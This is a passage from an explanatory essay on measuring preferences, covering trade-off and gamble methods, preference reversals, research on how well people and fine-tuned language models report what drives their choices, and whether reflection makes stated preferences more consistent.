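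2. The measurer puts 11 in place of the 6 and asks again. The usual operation now gives 5 or 11 years and the new one gives 2 or Y. Suppose you say 17.
3. The measurer puts 17 in place of the 11, and continues until the answers cover the range they are interested in.

Each time, you give up the same thing, which is the difference between 5 years and 2 if you have the first disease. Let a be the weight you put on having the first disease and b the weight on having the second. Your first two answers mean that

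b × (u(11) − u(6)) = a × (u(5) − u(2))

b × (u(17) − u(11)) = a × (u(5) − u(2)).

The right-hand sides are the same, so u(11) − u(6) = u(17) − u(11). The steps from 6 to 11 and from 11 to 17 are therefore equal in utility, and this equation doesn't contain the weights. The result holds even if you distort the probabilities or don't know them, as long as you give the diseases the same weights throughout.

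Wakker and Deneffe kept the answers of 41 people, who gave 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years on average. The steps grow from 5.3 years to 8.4, so people needed more and more extra years to make up for the same sacrifice, and each extra year added less utility than the last. The same people then gave certainty equivalents, and 20 of them also gave probability equivalents. To give a probability equivalent, they said what chance of the longest life, with 6 years otherwise, would be as good as each shorter life for certain.

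| Years for certain | Chance implied by the trade-off answers | Average chance people gave |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3 | 25% | 53.5% |
| 17.0 | 50% | 69.8% |
| 23.1 | 75% | 87.5% |

The certainty equivalents were closer. A 50 per cent chance of the longest life should have been as good as 17.0 years, but people said 15.2. In a similar experiment with money, the certainty equivalents didn't differ significantly from the trade-off answers, while the probability equivalents were again too high.

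The averages from the life experiment also give a rough check on whether probability weighting could be responsible. On the trade-off scale, 15.2 years has a utility of about 0.42, so people gave a 50 per cent chance a weight of about 0.42. But they found 11.3 years, with a utility of 0.25, as good as a 53.5 per cent chance. They would have to give this higher chance a weight of only 0.25, which makes no sense because a higher chance should get more weight. Only some of the people answered both sets of questions, so the comparison isn't exact, but the difference is large. Wakker and Deneffe suggest that people who have to answer with a probability pay more attention to probabilities, and so mind the risk more.

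The trade-off method has its own weakness, because each question uses the last answer. Suppose your true first answer is 11, but you say 12 by mistake. The next question starts from 12, so you will probably say about 18 instead of 17, and every later answer will also be about a year too high. If the errors are independent and of similar size, Wakker and Deneffe expect the error in the ninth answer to be three times as large as in the first. Random errors partly cancel, so the total error grows only with the square root of the number of answers. A steady bias can do less harm. If you always ask for a bit too much in return for the sacrifice, by the same amount of utility each time, the steps are too long but still equal.

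A measurer can check for errors by repeating the sequence with a different sacrifice and seeing whether the same steps come out equal. But consistent answers aren't always a good sign. Wakker and Deneffe noticed that 16 of 81 people added the same number each time. Their utility may really have been linear, or they may have chosen the easiest way to finish the questionnaire.

The method also needs outcomes that can vary by small amounts, such as years or money. You can't ask for slightly more of "the job you most want" unless you turn the job into something like a salary. The standard gamble needs only the three jobs and a range of chances, so it is more convenient here, even though its answers seem to be the most distorted.

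### When the order of the questions matters

Asking a question may also change the answer to the next one. MacIver's *Order dependence in preference elicitation* gives an example where this is reasonable. Someone offers you $100, or $200 if a set of 1,000 logical formulas can all be true together. Finding out could take an enormous amount of work, so you take the $100. But suppose they had first offered $200 if a particular solution makes them all true. Checking a solution is much easier than finding one, so you check it, see that it works and take the $200. If they now make the original offer, you take the $200 again, because you know the formulas can all be true.

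You wanted more money all along, and neither answer was a mistake given what you had worked out when you gave it. MacIver argues that the standard theory describes people who have already thought through everything that follows from their beliefs. For anyone else, a question can supply part of the reasoning. Requiring later answers to match earlier ones could leave you worse off, because you would be stuck with the $100.

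The same thing can happen with jobs if you have to work out your indifference point. After being asked how you would pay the rent without a salary, you might ask for a higher chance than you would have a minute earlier. An anchor could have the same effect without giving you any reason to change your mind. To tell these apart, it helps to ask what you learned from the first question, and whether you would still change your answer if someone had simply told you the same thing.

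The order of the questions doesn't explain the gap between the two kinds of equivalent. Hershey and Schoemaker found the gap in both orders, and Sprenger found no effect when he changed the order of his tasks. Wakker and Deneffe always asked for probability equivalents last, so tiredness or practice may have added to the differences they found.

### Bias, imprecision or construction

People may have stable preferences but report them with bias. The evidence for this reading is strongest where the errors are predictable and go away when the question changes. Anchoring on the prize explains why people overprice long shots, and reversals are less common when the price is found through choices. Some students also agreed that they had made a mistake. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 who had played for real money, and six changed an answer after a little persuasion.

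Three more changed their answers only when the interviewer showed them how those answers could cost them money. If you price the long shot at $6 and the safe bet at $4, he can sell you the long shot for $6, swap it for the safe bet, which you say you prefer, and buy that back for $4. You have lost $2 and own neither bet, and he can start again. The last two students understood this and still refused to change. One student said he used "two different models" to value a bet and to pick the better of two bets, and wouldn't change them, so it is hard to describe him as misreporting a single preference.

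Another reading is that preferences are stable but imprecise, so each answer comes from somewhere in a range. This would explain why answers vary, and it can also explain why most reversals go one way. Nobody would price the safe bet above $4, since that is the most it can pay, but the long shot could plausibly be worth anything from $2 to $9. If people pick a price at random from that range, they will put the long shot above a safe bet priced at $3.75 three times out of four. If they also choose each bet half the time, the expected kind of reversal should occur in 37.5 per cent of cases and the opposite kind in 12.5 per cent.

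That three-to-one ratio is close to the result for buying prices. For selling prices the ratio was nearly fourteen to one, so imprecision could explain it only with a much wider range or some help from anchoring. Imprecision also seems to predict that reversals happen when people don't much mind which bet they get. In the first experiment, people rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4. When they chose the safe bet, the average rating was 3.06 if their prices agreed with the choice and 3.10 if they didn't. So the students who reversed felt that they had a clear preference when they chose.

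Imprecision explains the round-trip result even less well. If your answers were scattered over a range, the chance you give on the return from $40 should be below 50 per cent about as often as above it. In Wakker and Deneffe's life experiment, 14 of the 20 people gave chances that were too high in all three questions, and nobody gave chances that were too low or exactly right in all three.

On the third reading, people form the preference while they answer. Slovic defended this view at length in 1995, and Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, had already applied it to surveys about what nature is worth. They compare the designer of such a survey to an architect, who helps build a value, rather than an archaeologist, who uncovers one. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic had asked in 1988 in what sense preferences exist if two procedures rank the same options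 differently.

The best evidence Gregory and colleagues describe is a 1979 study by Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff. People judged how serious a death from each of 34 causes was for society, compared with a standard loss of $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. The second group should have given numbers a hundred times as large, but the two groups gave almost the same numbers. On average, the first group judged a death caused by alcohol to be 0.91 times as serious as the $1,000,000 loss, and the second judged it to be 0.89 times as serious as the $10,000 loss. That makes the death equivalent to $910,000 or $8,900, depending on the question.

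It would be hard to call either sum a biased report of the true one. But the two groups' averages for the 34 causes had a correlation of 0.94, so people weren't making everything up. They had fairly stable views about which deaths were worse, and by how much, but no settled way of turning those views into dollars.

Something similar may be true of jobs and probabilities. You might consistently feel that losing your job would be a bigger change than getting the better one, but have no settled way to convert that feeling into a chance of unemployment you would accept. The measurer's question would then supply part of the conversion, for example by making your present job the thing you stand to lose. Gregory and colleagues expect this problem to be worst for things that people never buy or sell. Most people know what they would pay for groceries because they have bought them often, but very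 few have ever traded a job for a 0.68 chance of another one.

Each reading may be right about different preferences. With the bets, everyone wanted more money and could see the odds, and much of the inconsistency was bias from a poor way of working out prices. With the deaths, it isn't obvious that a better way of asking would have uncovered a sum that already existed. An indifference point between jobs is probably somewhere between these cases. If asking from both ends gives you 0.50 and 0.69, and you can trace the difference to a fear of loss that you don't endorse, you have a reason to prefer the lower number. If you can't trace it to anything, neither question gives you a reason to believe the average of about 0.60.

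## How accurately people and language models report what drives their choices

When you trace an indifference point to a fear of loss, you assume that you can tell what drives your choices. Psychologists have tested this assumption by secretly changing something about a choice and asking people what influenced them. They have also used many of a person's choices to estimate how much weight the person gives to each feature of the options, then compared those estimates with the weights the person reports.

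### Weights as rates of exchange

Suppose you are choosing between homes to rent that differ in size and in how quiet they are. Score each feature from 0 for the worst home on offer to 1 for the best. In the simplest model, the value of a home to you is

V = 0.6 × size + 0.3 × quiet,

where 0.6 and 0.3 are your weights. One unit of size adds 0.6, and it takes two units of quiet to add as much, so you should be willing to trade one unit of size for two of quiet. A home that gains 0.1 in size and loses 0.2 in quiet is exactly as good to you as before. Your two weights therefore determine a whole set of indifference points, and if you can report the weights accurately, you can calculate those points instead of searching for each one.

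You can also use the weights to calculate a probability equivalent. A home that is best on both features is worth 0.9, the largest but noisiest home is worth 0.6, and a home that is worst on both is worth 0. If you rank gambles by expected utility and V measures your utility, the large noisy home is as good as a gamble with a 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67 chance of the best home and a 0.33 chance of the worst. Your attitude to risk could change this figure, as it could when you start from strength of feeling.

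A weight means little unless you know the range it applies to. If the homes run from 1,000 to 3,000 square feet, one unit of size is 2,000 square feet. If the largest home has 1,500 square feet, one unit is 500, and the same preference gives size a weight of 0.15. If someone says that size matters twice as much as quiet without thinking about how much the homes differ, you can't tell how much quiet they would give up for more space.

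The weights you use may also differ from the ones you think you should use. For example, a parent might choose a school based on the commute while believing that the choice should depend on the maths curriculum. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, says that parents need to know both sets of weights. The experiments below mostly test whether people know what actually influenced them.

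### Causes that people miss

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the best-known case against self-knowledge, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and picked the pair they thought was the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but no one mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position had mattered, nearly everyone said it hadn't.

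People also blamed things that had made no difference. In another of the studies, 90 students watched a short documentary, some while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on how they rated the film, but 55 per cent of the students who heard it thought it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people answer such questions by judging how plausible a cause seems, using theories they share with everyone around them, rather than by looking inward. A noisy saw seems a good reason to dislike a film, but few would think they liked a pair of stockings because of its place on a table. If this is right, someone who wasn't there should be able to guess the answers people give.

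Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a job applicant's folder. The researchers varied five things, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Each reader made four judgements about the applicant, then estimated how much each of the five things had affected each judgement. Observers who never saw a folder guessed how such things would affect someone's judgement.

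| Judgement | Correlation of readers' reports with the true effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers knew what had affected their judgement of her intelligence, but observers did just as well, with a correlation of 0.98. Readers' reports about the other judgements also matched the observers', but were wrong. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even the accurate reports came from a general theory, which happened to be correct about intelligence.

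These correlations are weak evidence because each is based on only five pairs of averages, one pair for each factor that varied. An observed correlation of 0.14 is therefore compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.9. Critics who reanalysed the data with different statistical tests found clear evidence that readers knew something about their own judgements.

Averages can also hide what individuals know. Suppose the spilled coffee makes half the readers like the applicant more and the other half like her equally less, and every reader reports this effect correctly. The average effect and the average reported effect are then both zero, so the experiment can't show that any reader knew how the spill affected her judgment. Each woman read only one folder, so no one could work out what had influenced her individually.

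The stockings raise a similar problem. Suppose 40 of every 100 shoppers took the right-most pair and 10 took the left-most. If position had no effect, each of the four pairs would get about 25, so position probably changed the choice of about 15 of those 40. The other 25 may have been right to deny that it mattered to them. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that people may often have been right to name another cause as more important, and that some may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong.

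Adair and Spinner's *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that the review of earlier research was selective, and that agreement between participants and observers is poor evidence that participants lack access to their own minds, because two people can reach the same answer in different ways. For example, you could conclude that a soup is salty by tasting it, and I could conclude the same by reading the recipe.

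*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply to sceptics about introspection, argues that they have confused the psychological causes of a decision process with the process itself. A shopper might know that she compared the fabrics and thought the last pair felt softest, without knowing that its position made it feel softer. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help much with measuring her preferences, because you would want to know whether position changed which pair she thought softest before treating her choice as a fact about what she values.

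People can also fail to notice that their attitudes have changed. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1973 experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman on busing, which meant transporting children to different schools to reduce racial segregation. High school students gave their opinions and later discussed the policy in groups with another student, who was secretly working for the researchers and argued against the group's view. Most of the students who had supported busing came to oppose it. When the researchers asked these students for their original opinions, and reminded them that the answers could be checked, they remembered on average opposing it all along. Likewise, if your indifference point moves while you think about a gamble, you might believe you have found the point you started with.

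All of this is compatible with knowing what you prefer. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans. They would probably agree that you can know you prefer your present job to a gamble, and deny only that you can tell by introspection what made you prefer it.

### Explaining a choice you didn't make

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), the psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall and their colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. For three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

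People noticed about 13 per cent of the swaps at once. Including everyone who later claimed to have suspected something raises the figure only to about a quarter. The rest of the time, people explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected a few seconds earlier. Some mentioned details, such as earrings, that appeared only in the rejected photograph. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

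The earrings can't have been the reason for the original choice, so people can clearly invent a reason and believe it. It is less clear whether they knew their preferences. They chose one face before the swap, and may afterwards have forgotten which one it was or not paid attention to the photograph in their hand. They had no reason to suspect the experimenter of cheating, and little reason to look carefully if they found the two faces almost equally attractive. They might also have explained their choice correctly if no one had swapped the photographs.

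Still, choice blindness is a problem for anyone who uses explanations to check an indifference point. If you told an interviewer 0.70 and she wrote down 0.80 by mistake, you might give her a good reason for 0.80, which would seem to confirm the wrong number.

### A hundred choices between homes

Testing whether people know their own weights requires estimating each person's weights separately, which takes many choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, did this in five studies with 1,144 people, of whom 723 made choices and 421 observed someone else's.

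In two of the studies, each person made 100 choices between hypothetical homes to rent. A table described the homes by nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and people had to wait seven seconds before choosing. In a third study, people chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. People were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not warned that they would have to report it. Afterwards, they rated how much they had cared about each feature, from not at all to completely.

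Morris and colleagues then found the weights that best fitted each person's choices. People often take shortcuts, though earlier researchers had assumed that everyone adds up weighted features, as in the formula for V. Some people decide by a single feature, some give equal weight to every feature they care about, and others consider only which home is better on each feature, not by how much. Morris and colleagues allowed for these shortcuts and their combinations, and found that only 40 per cent of people used the full weighted sum.

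The table gives the average correlation between the weights people reported and the weights that fitted their choices.

| Study | Everyone | Without people who used a single feature |
|---|---|---|
| Homes, same choices for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Homes, different choices for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 |

The second column matters because about half the people in the two housing studies used a single feature, compared with 15 per cent in the film study. People who used a single feature could get a perfect correlation just by naming it. They also had no rate of exchange between features to know. If your weights are 1 for size and 0 for quiet, no amount of quiet makes up for losing any size. But the correlations fall only slightly without these people, so the others also knew a good deal about their weights.

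The result surprised decision scientists. Morris and colleagues described the housing task to 147 of them and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their average prediction was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted a higher value.

A high correlation between your reported and true weights doesn't guarantee that you know your rates of exchange. Suppose your true weights for size, quiet and kitchen quality are 0.6, 0.3 and 0, and you report 0.6, 0.45 and 0.3. The correlation is 1, because both sets of weights are evenly spaced and in the same order. But your reported weights imply that a unit of size is worth 1.33 units of quiet, when you actually trade it for 2.

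The average size of the errors is more informative. In the first housing study, the reported and fitted weights differed by 0.13 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. If your true weights are 0.6 for size and 0.3 for quiet, errors of 0.13 could lead you to report 0.47 for size and 0.43 for quiet, or 0.73 and 0.17. You would think a unit of size was worth 1.1 or 4.3 units of quiet instead of 2. The indifference point for the large noisy home would be 0.52 or 0.81 instead of 0.67.

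Some of this error probably comes from the researchers' model rather than from the people. For example, the model assumes that people keep the same weights for all 100 choices and that one feature doesn't change the value of another. Morris and colleagues therefore regard their figures as a lower limit on how accurate people are. But people rated how much they had *cared* about each feature, and someone who rates size at 60 and quiet at 30 may not mean that they would trade size for quiet at a rate of one to two.

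People knew less about how they had combined the features. Only 35 and 36 per cent of people in the housing studies correctly reported which of the three shortcuts they had and hadn't used, and only 47 per cent did in the film study. Guessing would have given about 17 per cent. Being wrong about how you decide is more serious than a small error in a weight, because if you think you weigh size against quiet but actually decide on size alone, you will expect to accept trades that you would refuse.

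### Comparing deciders with observers

An accurate report could still come from inference. After 100 choices, you might notice that you kept picking the larger home and conclude that size matters to you. You would then have learned your weights by observing your choices, as anyone watching you could.

Morris and colleagues therefore showed observers all the choices that one person, the decider, had made, and asked them to report the decider's weights. They paid only the observers for accuracy. If the deciders had relied only on their own choices and on common knowledge about homes and films, the observers should have done about as well. But the observers' average correlation was 0.17 lower than the deciders' for homes (about 0.63) and 0.25 lower for films (about 0.32). The deciders' reports explained twice as much of the variation in the weights as the observers' reports did for homes, and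 five times as much for films.

So people know something about their own weights that isn't visible in their choices, though they may not have learned it by introspection. For example, you might already believe that you would hate a small home, which an observer wouldn't know. Morris and colleagues think such beliefs are unlikely to explain the whole difference. People with more experience of choosing homes or films, who should have better theories about themselves, were no more accurate. Observers were also no more accurate about people of a similar background to their own, but this second finding is fairly weak evidence, since two people of the same age and background can have very different beliefs about themselves.

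People may also be remembering a decision. After a few tables of nine features, you might decide to go by size and use quiet to break ties. You could later report this rule, while an observer would have to work it out from your choices. This would be first-person knowledge, but it would come from making up your mind about the weights rather than detecting weights you already had. It would therefore be at least as good evidence for careful consideration as for an inner sense. Morris and colleagues admit that their task may have pushed people towards simple strategies, which are easier to be aware of, although people who used more complicated ones were also fairly accurate.

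People's accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues gave them questionnaires about how much insight they had into themselves, but the answers didn't predict who would be accurate. So someone's confidence that they know what they want is a poor reason to trust the weights they report.

### Weights, causes and exact points

The shoppers' denial that position mattered is consistent with other people knowing how much they cared about size. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report a cause accurately when it is easy to notice and seems a plausible reason for the choice. A labelled feature in a table, such as size, meets both conditions. They also noticed that stockbrokers and clinical psychologists could report to some extent how much weight they gave different factors, and suggested that these professionals were repeating rules from their training. To test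 this, they proposed comparing what a stockbroker says about himself with what he says about another stockbroker.

The comparison with observers is similar to that test, and the newer results do count against Nisbett and Wilson, who held that people's reports should generally be no more accurate than observers' predictions. Their observers had only a short description of the situation, but those in the newer studies saw every choice and were still less accurate than the people who had made them.

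But you can know your weights well and still be unaware of other causes of your choices. Morris and colleagues randomized the order of the two homes so that position wouldn't distort the weights, and the reports covered only features and shortcuts. Someone who always leaned slightly towards the home on the right, without noticing it, could have scored very well.

Even a small bias of this kind can matter at the indifference point. Suppose your weights are 0.6 for size and 0.3 for quiet. One home is larger by 0.1, which adds 0.06 to its value, so the other has to be quieter by 0.2 to be as good. Now suppose that, without realising it, you add 0.03 to the value of whichever home is in the right-hand column. If the quieter home is on the right, you will be indifferent when it is quieter by only 0.1. If it is on the left, it will have to be quieter by 0.3, which is three times as much, even if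 you know your weights exactly.

You can also know roughly what matters to you without knowing your exact indifference point. In the film study, the average correlation for each person's three most important features was only 0.42, so people knew which features they had used better than they knew how those features compared. Real decisions are probably harder, because few come as a table, and Morris and colleagues expect people to be less aware of a feature's influence when no one has listed it for them. When you compare two jobs, you might know that pay matters about twice as much to you as free evenings, but not know that you favour whichever offer you heard about last, or whether you would take a 0.69 chance of the better one.

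### Language models with known weights

Researchers can only estimate a person's true weights from the choices that person makes, but they can instill the weights that guide the choices of a language model, the kind of program that runs a chatbot. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Self-Interpretability* with two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

1. They invented 100 situations in which a character makes one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, buys flats that differ in five features, such as floor area and ceiling height.
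2. They gave each feature a random weight between −100 and 100, so that Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.
3. They trained each model on 50 choices per character that followed these weights. The weights themselves never appeared in the training.
4. They gave the models new choices and estimated the weights that the models were now using. These had a correlation of 0.84 with the intended weights for GPT-4o, and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.
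5. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they would weigh each feature when choosing for that character.

The weights GPT-4o reported had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights it used, and the correlation for the smaller model was 0.50. The models couldn't have inferred the answers from their earlier choices, because no conversation contained both choices and reports. They couldn't have relied on common sense either, since the weights were random. When Plunkett and colleagues asked the original models, which hadn't learned the preferences, the same questions, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01.

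Plunkett and colleagues then trained each model to report more accurately by giving it the correct weights for half of the characters. On the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The models hadn't just memorised the answers for particular characters, because the training also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences no one had instilled. For these, the models chose according to whatever they had already learned about such people, and the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model.

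Even with a correlation of 0.75, the reports are far from exact. If the reported and true weights both followed bell curves, the reports would put two randomly chosen features in the right order about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent at a correlation of 0.54. A rate of exchange also requires the ratio between the weights, which is much harder to get right than their order.

Plunkett and colleagues compare the trained models with the people in the housing studies, whose correlations were about as high. The comparison is loose because the people had not practiced reporting their weights or been shown any correct answers. They also reported on their own choices, while the models chose on behalf of Macbeth. An accurate report about Macbeth shows that a model can describe a preference that guides its output, but not that the model has preferences of its own.

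### Retrieving a fact or examining a process

An accurate report also doesn't show how the model arrived at it. You can probably say how much you weigh without standing on a scale, because you remember the number. Training a model to choose large flats for Macbeth may also have taught it that Macbeth likes large flats, and the model could retrieve that fact without examining how it chooses. Plunkett and colleagues raise this possibility and don't claim that the models introspect.

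Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, propose two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model's report must depend on its internal states in a way that no one could reproduce from the input alone, and the model must represent something about those states, not just use them. A model that labels a review as angry uses its internal representation of anger, but no one would conclude that it is examining that representation. The two conditions require something close to an inner sense, which a model could lack and still report accurately.

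Singh and colleagues applied these conditions to other experiments that seemed to show introspection. In some, a model had to predict labels that researchers had calculated from its internal activity. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could predict the labels from the input words as well as the model could, so the model didn't need access to its own activity. In another experiment, researchers had altered a model's internal activity directly to push it towards a concept, and the model had to detect the change. Singh and colleagues added cases in which ordinary text pushed the model towards the same concept, and four models often reported these as tampering too. The models seemed to detect that something was unusual, but not what had caused it.

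The experiment with random weights does better on the first condition, and Singh and colleagues say it has strong controls against guessing from the input. But they caution that the reports may come from stored knowledge instead of monitoring the decision as it happens. More accurate reports wouldn't settle this, because stored knowledge can also be accurate.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also check whether the parts of a model that produce its choices also produce its reports. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a family of models whose internal workings anyone can inspect. They trained the models only on choices.

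The largest model learned to choose accurately well before it learned to report accurately. Early in training, the weights it used correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the weights it used. Later, the first correlation had risen to 0.92 and the second to 0.83. Smaller models learned to choose nearly as well but never learned to report the new preferences accurately.

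Atkinson and colleagues then looked for what had changed in the model, which processes text through a series of 64 layers. They removed parts of what it had learned, layer by layer, and found that the later version relied on preferences stored five or six layers earlier. They suspect that a model can report a preference only if it is stored early enough for the parts that put things into words to use it. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a 40-layer model that had failed to give accurate reports. Its reports became markedly more accurate.

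They also compared 32 pairs of models in which both models chose well for the same character but only one reported its weights accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each newly trained part contributed to choosing and to reporting, then scored how similar the two patterns were, with 1 meaning identical and 0 meaning unrelated. The average score was 0.34 for the models that reported accurately and 0.08 for the others. In the models that reported accurately, the contributions to both tasks peaked at layer 38. In the others, the contributions to reporting also peaked at layer 38, but those to choosing peaked at layer 49, which may be too late for a report to use.

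Atkinson and colleagues built all the accurate models in this comparison on the later version of the large model and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier version. The score may therefore partly reflect how long the underlying model had trained, not only whether the reports were accurate. A better test would compare accurate and inaccurate models built on the same version.

If the result holds up, it makes one version of the stored-fact objection less likely, namely that the model keeps one record of Macbeth's preferences for choosing flats and a completely separate one for answering questions about them. But the model may still use the same stored preference for both purposes without representing anything about its own processing, so we still don't know whether it meets Singh and colleagues' second condition. That would resemble the transparency account, on which you learn what you prefer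 by looking at the options rather than at your mind.

Someone who only wants to know how a model trades size against quiet mainly needs its reports to change when its choices do. A separate record of the weights can go out of date. If further training moved them from 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.5, the model might choose by the new weights and still report the old ones. Something like this seems to have happened early in the Qwen3 experiment. Before any training on the characters, the large model's reports matched its choices moderately well, probably because common sense shaped both. Training on random preferences changed the choices first, and for a long stretch the reports no longer described them.

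## Whether reflection makes stated preferences more reliable

People whose answers disagree with each other, or with their choices, can look at both and think again. This takes time and effort, so careful consideration is worth its cost only if it improves the answers. Suppose you first put your indifference point at 0.70, and after an hour with a sheet of paper you put it at 0.62. The new answer could be an improvement in four ways:

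- It could be more *consistent*, meaning that it fits better with your other answers, such as the salary you would accept instead of the gamble.
- It could be more *stable*, so that you would give it again next month.
- It could be a better *prediction* of which offers you will accept, or of how satisfied you will be afterwards.
- You could *endorse* it more, standing by 0.62 even after seeing both numbers and how you reached them.

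An answer can become more consistent, more predictive of choices or more sincerely endorsed without improving in the other two ways. Someone who always answers 0.5 is perfectly consistent, but their answer predicts very little. Someone else could sincerely endorse 0.62 as their indifference point and still turn down an offer at 0.68, which that answer implies they would accept. Researchers have mostly measured consistency, probably because they can check it without knowing what anyone wants.

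### Showing people their own inconsistencies

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to choose between imaginary retirement investments, which fixed how much they could spend each year from the age of 65. The students faced the same choice in several formats. One screen might show an investment as two gambles in a row, each with a 50 per cent chance, and another might show it as a single gamble with the chances multiplied together. Expected utility theory requires students to choose the same investment on both screens.

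When a student's answers differed, the researchers put them side by side and asked whether the situations differed enough to justify different choices. The student could change one answer, both or neither. Students whose choices formed a cycle could rank the options or decline to. Students went through these steps twice in each session, and 237 of them came back two to four weeks later to start again. The table gives the share of possible violations that these 237 students committed.

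| Type of violation | First answers | End of second session |
|---|---|---|
| Different choices in different formats, all axioms | 22.4% | 8.4% |
| Circular choices | 38.1% | 5.3% |
| Different choices when chances are multiplied together | 26.1% | 8.9% |
| Different choices when a plan includes an earlier decision | 13.9% | 14.2% |

The last row is the exception. In the investment problem, you choose between a safe and a risky portfolio at 35, and if you take the risky one, you choose again at 50. The axiom requires you to make the same choice for age 50 whether you plan only that choice or the whole sequence, which includes giving up the safe portfolio. (The paper's introduction names a neighbouring axiom as the exception, but its results show that it is this one.) Perhaps people who have turned down a safe income keep comparing later outcomes with it. A simple model of this predicts that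 they will take more risks at 50, but about as many students became more cautious as became bolder.

Stability improved much less than consistency. The students' first answers in the two sessions agreed 68.1 per cent of the time, and their final answers 72.2 per cent. The gains in consistency also partly wore off. Students had an average of 1.1 circular sets of choices at the start of the first session and 0.1 at the end, but 0.8 when they came back. They may have understood their preferences and made mistakes again, as people do with arithmetic. Even so, anyone relying on this method would probably need to repeat it for each new decision.

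Benjamin and colleagues also estimated that the variance of the random error in the students' choices fell by about 70 per cent over the two sessions, while the average attitude to risk didn't change systematically. If the variance of the noise around your indifference point fell by as much, s would fall from 0.05 to about 0.027. With a true point of 0.70, you would then take a gamble at 0.75 about 86 per cent of the time instead of 73. Reflection would make the point easier to find without moving it. But their estimate assumes that expected utility describes what people really want and counts every departure from it as an error, so it can't be evidence for that assumption.

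No one has checked whether the students went on to invest as their revised answers implied. Their average age was about 21, so they were also not about to make such choices.

Reflection has had similar effects on opinions about public policy. Keeney, von Winterfeldt and Eppel's *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions* describes two "public value forums" in which selected members of the West German public considered long-term energy policy. Participants judged the options both intuitively and with a model that combined their values on several attributes, like the formula for choosing a home. The two methods often gave conflicting results. Participants were eager to resolve the conflicts and did so during the forum, tending towards more moderate options.

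The moderate options may have been better because each method picked up something the other missed. But people who split the difference between two answers would also end up with moderate options, and so might people who wanted to avoid an argument with the rest of the group.

### Rules that people want to follow

The students never said which rules they wanted their choices to follow in general. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 people this directly. For each of six axioms, people could have a choice made for them according to the axiom or make the choice themselves. Someone who accepted transitivity and chose A over B and B over C would automatically have A chosen over C. Their pay could depend on these decisions, so people had a reason to accept only rules they agreed with.

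People accepted each axiom about 85 per cent of the time. Those who had accepted an axiom still violated it in 30 per cent of the relevant choices, compared with 24 per cent for those who hadn't, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Nielsen and Rehbeck then showed people each conflict between an accepted axiom and their choices. People changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47 per cent of cases, gave up the axiom in 13 per cent and left the conflict as it was in 37 per cent.

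How often people corrected their violations varied a good deal by axiom. They corrected 78 per cent of violations of the axiom that if you choose A from three options, you also choose A when one of the others is removed. They corrected 66 per cent of transitivity violations, but only 34 per cent of violations of independence, the axiom that lets you carry an indifference point from one decision to another.

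*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reports a reanalysis and a new experiment with 451 people. It found evidence that people see violations as mistakes for only two of the six axioms, transitivity and the one about removing an option. The paper suggests that the others may be too complicated for people to recognise a violation even when someone points it out. If so, people who leave a choice unchanged may not be endorsing it.

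People can also have good reasons for violating an axiom. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, used gambles in which a computer draws a number from 1 to 100:

| Number drawn | 1–18 | 19–38 | 39–80 | 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Option B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

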